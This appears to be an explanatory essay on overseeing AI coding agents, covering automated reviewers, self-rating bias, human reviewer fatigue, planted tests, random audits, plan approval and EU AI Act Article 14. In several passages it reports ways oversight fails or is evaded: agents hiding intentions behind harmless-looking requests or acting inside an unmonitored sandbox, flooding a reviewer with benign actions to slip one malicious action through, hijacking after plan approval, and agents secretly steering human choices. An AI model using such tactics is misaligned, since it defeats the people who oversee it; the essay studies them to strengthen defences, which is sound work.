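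Some monitors handle long sessions better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of two to 64 turns. Two of them fell from near-perfect results on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and the short-session results didn't predict which two would fail. A company therefore has to test its own monitor on sessions as long as the ones its agents produce.

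Auto mode avoids some of this trouble by keeping most of the record from its classifier. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and command results, it became worse at catching overreach. The flat block rate across session lengths is encouraging too, but Anthropic reports session length only as the number of earlier prompts, and its longest group is 50 or more. An agent that works through the night may produce a far longer record.

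### Two models with the same blind spot

An automated reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the agent in Ji and colleagues' stress test. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes its reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. If the agent and reviewer both wrongly assume that a vague request covers a particular task, the reviewer won't catch the error. Ji and colleagues tested only one agent model, so their results don't show how many misses came from such shared errors.

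Models can also be more lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk, presenting the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own earlier work. On ordinary programming tasks, the AUROC for separating correct from faulty code fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when a model wrote and rated the code in one reply.

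Telling a model that it had written the code did little to make it more lenient. The leniency came from the action's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI review actions in a separate call, which should remove most of this bias. A company whose agent checks its own work in the same conversation gets much less protection, and may not discover this if it tests the check on a fixed set of examples written by other models.

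A company needs a different model to cover gaps in what the first one knows, because a fresh conversation with the same model has the same gaps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites an experiment in which three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor, for the same amount of computing. Two reviewers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss only about 3% if their errors were independent, but still 17% if they always failed on the same cases. Real pairs presumably fall in between. If either reviewer can block an action, false alarms could almost double, although that is acceptable as long as a blocked agent only has to retry.

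Models from different companies also differ in how severely they rate failures. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions on a scale of 1 to 10, and some were consistently harsher than others. A threshold that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for its replacement, so a company that changes models needs to set the threshold again.

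### Who checks the reviewer?

People already rely heavily on these systems. By April, most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app within OpenAI were in Auto-review mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Many of its users have probably never compared it with the alternatives.

Auto mode is clearly an improvement for developers who would otherwise turn off permission checks, since it blocked some unauthorised actions even in the stress test. It probably also helps those who approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action. But people can't easily tell which group they belong to, and they may move from one to another after a few weeks of uneventful automatic approvals.

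Research on automation complacency suggests that developers will inspect an agent's finished work less carefully once an automated reviewer approves its actions, since the reviewer is usually right and developers have other work to do. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would hear from the reviewer about once every three days. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers' inspections do become less careful. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so developers may also have more work to inspect.

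Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions might make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. They recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside it and don't expect such a system to offer guarantees.

Users notice when the reviewer blocks something harmless, but a dangerous action it approves looks like any other approved action until the damage appears. If an update made it miss twice as many dangerous actions but raise half as many false alarms, most users would think the reviewer had improved.

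## How should limited human attention be spent?

People can find an automated reviewer's mistakes by checking some of the actions it approved, but they have time to check very few. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) combines figures that Anthropic has published about the agents its staff use. Each week, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The value of those 50 readings depends on which transcripts people receive and how often they recognise harm in them.

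### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, at least in a simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain workload and then declines:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, load is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, and then r falls by two percentage points with each further review. It reaches 50% at the fiftieth review and stays at 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

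Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents. A guard, made of simple rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one uses up the reviewer's capacity on harmless actions. Turan looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through in total.

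| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't fit it to data, so the harm from sending everything follows from that assumption. The percentages also come from an unusual set of actions. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and one person labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. Other reviewers might well disagree with those labels. When a language model played reviewers with different attitudes, the cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

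The model is still useful for working out when a guard helps. Even an exhausted reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five, so if actions arrived in random order, sending everything would beat sending a random selection. A guard helps by holding back harmless actions, so it should help more in ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and could come at any point. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 1,000 has a 24% chance of stopping it. If a guard sends the reviewer 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones, the reviewer sees only about 50 actions and the chance rises to 78%.

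Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh, though. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If we use those rates instead of Turan's curve, the same guard would raise the chance of stopping the dangerous action from roughly 5% to 15% at best, so the action would still usually get through. A company therefore needs to know how well its reviewers do when they are fresh, as well as how quickly they tire.

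### Overloading a reviewer on purpose

Someone who controls an agent could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero, and about 250 to reach the maximum of 80%. A more selective guard therefore delays this attack but doesn't prevent it. Because the attack depends on volume, it would also make sense to pause any agent that suddenly makes far more requests than usual.

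An accident could have the same effect. Pistillo and colleagues note that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such delays to governments, because longer delays would be an early sign that reviewers can't keep up.

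### Test injection

Airport screeners also look for things that almost never appear, and many airports use test injection to measure how well they do it. Software called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a test. The share of test items that screeners report estimates their hit rate. Real threats can't be used to calculate this rate, because nobody knows how many screeners miss.

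In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The software added a test item to 2.9% of bags. Some test images are much harder than others, so a score from a few tests is mostly luck. Buser and colleagues calculated each score's reliability, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill. On average, reliability reached 0.7 after 125 tests per person, 0.8 after 214 and 0.9 after 481. A score with a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

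Collecting that many tests from one reviewer could take a long time. A developer who answers 100 permission prompts a day, three of them tests, would reach 125 tests in about two months. If one analyst read all 50 of Anthropic's weekly transcripts and 3% of them were tests, reaching 125 would take more than a year and a half. A company can estimate a whole team's hit rate much sooner by pooling everyone's results. If the team catches 80 of 100 planted cases, its true hit rate on such cases is probably between 71% and 87%.

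Airport screeners who scored higher on the projected images were also more likely to find real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry the items through the checkpoint in their bags. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats.

One likely reason is that screeners can recognise some of the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of projected images and found a substantial share unrealistic. If a reviewer spots a third of the tests because they look artificial and catches 60% of the others, the measured hit rate is 73%, although the reviewer would catch only 60% of realistic threats. Tests also become less informative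 with repeated use. The average hit rate at the European airport rose to around 90% over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

A high hit rate can also come from flagging too much. A screener who flagged every bag would pass every test, and so would a developer who refused every command. Companies therefore need to plant harmless cases too, or count how often reviewers refuse real actions that turn out to be harmless.

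#### Does it improve detection?

Test injection makes targets less rare and gives reviewers feedback, both of which should help against the prevalence effect. Wolfe's short bursts of frequent targets helped in the laboratory, but airport tests are spread thinly through the day, so that result may not carry over. Scores rose at the European airport, but every screener took the tests, so there was no comparison group to show whether the tests caused the rise. A convincing trial would give tests to a randomly chosen half of the screeners, then compare how many real smuggled objects each half found.

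The closest evidence on agents comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants improved after receiving feedback. But every participant received it, so that experiment had no comparison group either.

With agents, test injection has a better record as a way of measuring people. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a test injection, but it covered people who approve commands, not the safety staff who read flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of such staff, and they quote Anthropic acknowledging that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps.

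Testing only the monitor could give a company false confidence. If a monitor flags 90% of planted attacks, later filters pass half of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see, the whole process catches 36%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that companies report what share of planted attacks reach a person and what share of those the person escalates. Anthropic currently reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many get through the later filters.

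Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards the score instead of its purpose. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the tests look like.

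### Random audits

Planted tests can contain only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. An auditor who reads randomly chosen sessions may find something new, including harm that every monitor missed. If the auditor checks a share f of all sessions, each harmful session has a chance of 1 − f of escaping. The chance of checking at least one of k harmful sessions is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

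| Harmful sessions | Chance of finding at least one when checking 1% | When checking 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Auditing 1% of sessions is a reasonable way to discover harmful things that agents do regularly, but it will almost certainly miss a single theft. It can also be slow. If one session a day is harmful, the audit needs 69 days to have a better than even chance of finding one.

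These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful session, which is optimistic. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment recognised only 30 of 71 silent faults. An auditor with the same recognition rate would have about a one in three chance, rather than 63%, of finding at least one of the 100 harmful sessions in a 1% audit. Only the recognition rate, not the formula, needs testing on people who review agents, and a company could measure it by planting known cases among the sessions it audits.

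Auditors can often improve their chance of finding harmful sessions by checking risky ones more heavily. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions, ten of them harmful, and time for 1,000 audits. Choosing at random gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one harmful session. Now suppose 5,000 of the sessions involve stored credentials, and eight of the ten harmful ones are among them. If the company uses half its audits on those 5,000 and half on the rest, its chance rises to 57%. But if it has misjudged the risk and all ten are among the rest, the chance falls to 5%. It should still audit some ordinary sessions, because only those audits could reveal the misjudgement.

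If 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts were harmful and Anthropic's staff picked their 50 at random, they would have only a 5% chance of reading a harmful one. Anthropic first narrows the flags with automated filters and summaries, so what its staff find depends mostly on how well those steps work.

### Breaks, rotation and approval streaks

Researchers have tested breaks the longest, starting with Mackworth's clock, but mostly on people watching for simple signals. Airports use short shifts to keep detection from declining, and EU rules let screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, points out that little is known about how screeners' performance changes during a session, so the 20-minute rule is weak support for any particular limit on how long people review AI agents'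 activity.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee agents, and dividing long tasks among several people in shifts. They borrowed both ideas from other fields and didn't test them on people reviewing agents' work. In Turan's model, splitting the 125 actions among five fresh reviewers would stop every dangerous action, but only because fresh reviewers in the model make no mistakes. If reviewers resemble Anthropic's testers, a break could at best restore their initial detection rate, which was low.

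Rotation could mean changing who reviews agents' work or what a reviewer does. Yu and colleagues propose limiting each person's share of agents' pull requests, because approval rose as reviewers gained experience, but they didn't test this. A limit would help if repetition causes the rise, but achieve little if reviewers approve more because the agents' code has improved. It could also do harm by replacing someone who knows a project well with someone who doesn't. Moving a reviewer from one agent's code to another's is probably not enough, since people who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards most of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between work with and without AI, which might also preserve the skills that reviewers need.

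Yu and colleagues also propose streak audits, in which a second person inspects some of the work after a reviewer has approved many changes in a row. This proposal is untested too, and its value depends heavily on how often careful reviewers approve. In Yu and colleagues' data, the approval rate for pull requests reached 42% in the last tenth of reviews. At that rate, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 sequences of ten, so a streak would be worth investigating. But Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Even if they considered each prompt separately, they would approve 50 in a row about 22% of the time, so a streak would be very weak evidence of careless review.

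The time a reviewer takes may be more informative for permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. A reviewer who approves a long script in one second can't have read it. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

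### Plans instead of single steps

Asking people to approve a plan instead of each action reduces their workload while keeping them involved in the decision. Each instruction to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average, so approving one plan per instruction could replace 100 requests with about ten. Users also object to plans far more often than to single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. However, that evidence comes from ordinary use of an agent, not from a trial of whether approving plans prevents harm.

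A plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with developers who wrote detailed specifications, assuming that agents would follow them. Some also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, nobody would need to look at the source code. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to doubt this, because all the code with silent faults passed its automatic checks.

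Hijacking is a particular problem for plan approval because an agent may read an attacker's instructions long after the user has approved an honest plan. Approval therefore works best when software treats the approved plan as a limit and stops any later action that doesn't fit it. The user then spends attention on setting the limits, while software does the repetitive work of enforcing them.

An agent that writes its own plan may also influence the person who approves it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Some might have chosen it anyway, but the result is a reason to test reviewers with deliberately flawed plans as well as dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes more effort, so it makes most sense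 for a few important decisions.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty doesn't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most coding agents probably fall outside the duty, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, not by whether they act on their own.

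According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy if, as Wolfe thinks, people can hardly control the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. It also may not prevent deliberate lapses, since at least one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues skipped checks knowingly.

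The article sets no minimum hit rate and no limit on how many decisions one person may review, and it doesn't mention breaks or planted tests. A company could therefore give an overseer clear instructions and a stop button, assign them a thousand approvals a day, and plausibly argue that it had met the listed requirements. But people might not be able to oversee the system "effectively" under that workload, and results from planted tests would be much better evidence that they could than a log of approvals.

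The law requires human oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a company could send people only the riskier decisions and audit a sample of the rest.

*Article 14* is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses such as law enforcement and border control. As with two automated reviewers, the second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. They are more likely to make the same mistakes if the second can see that the first approved the match, or if both have spent the morning confirming correct matches.
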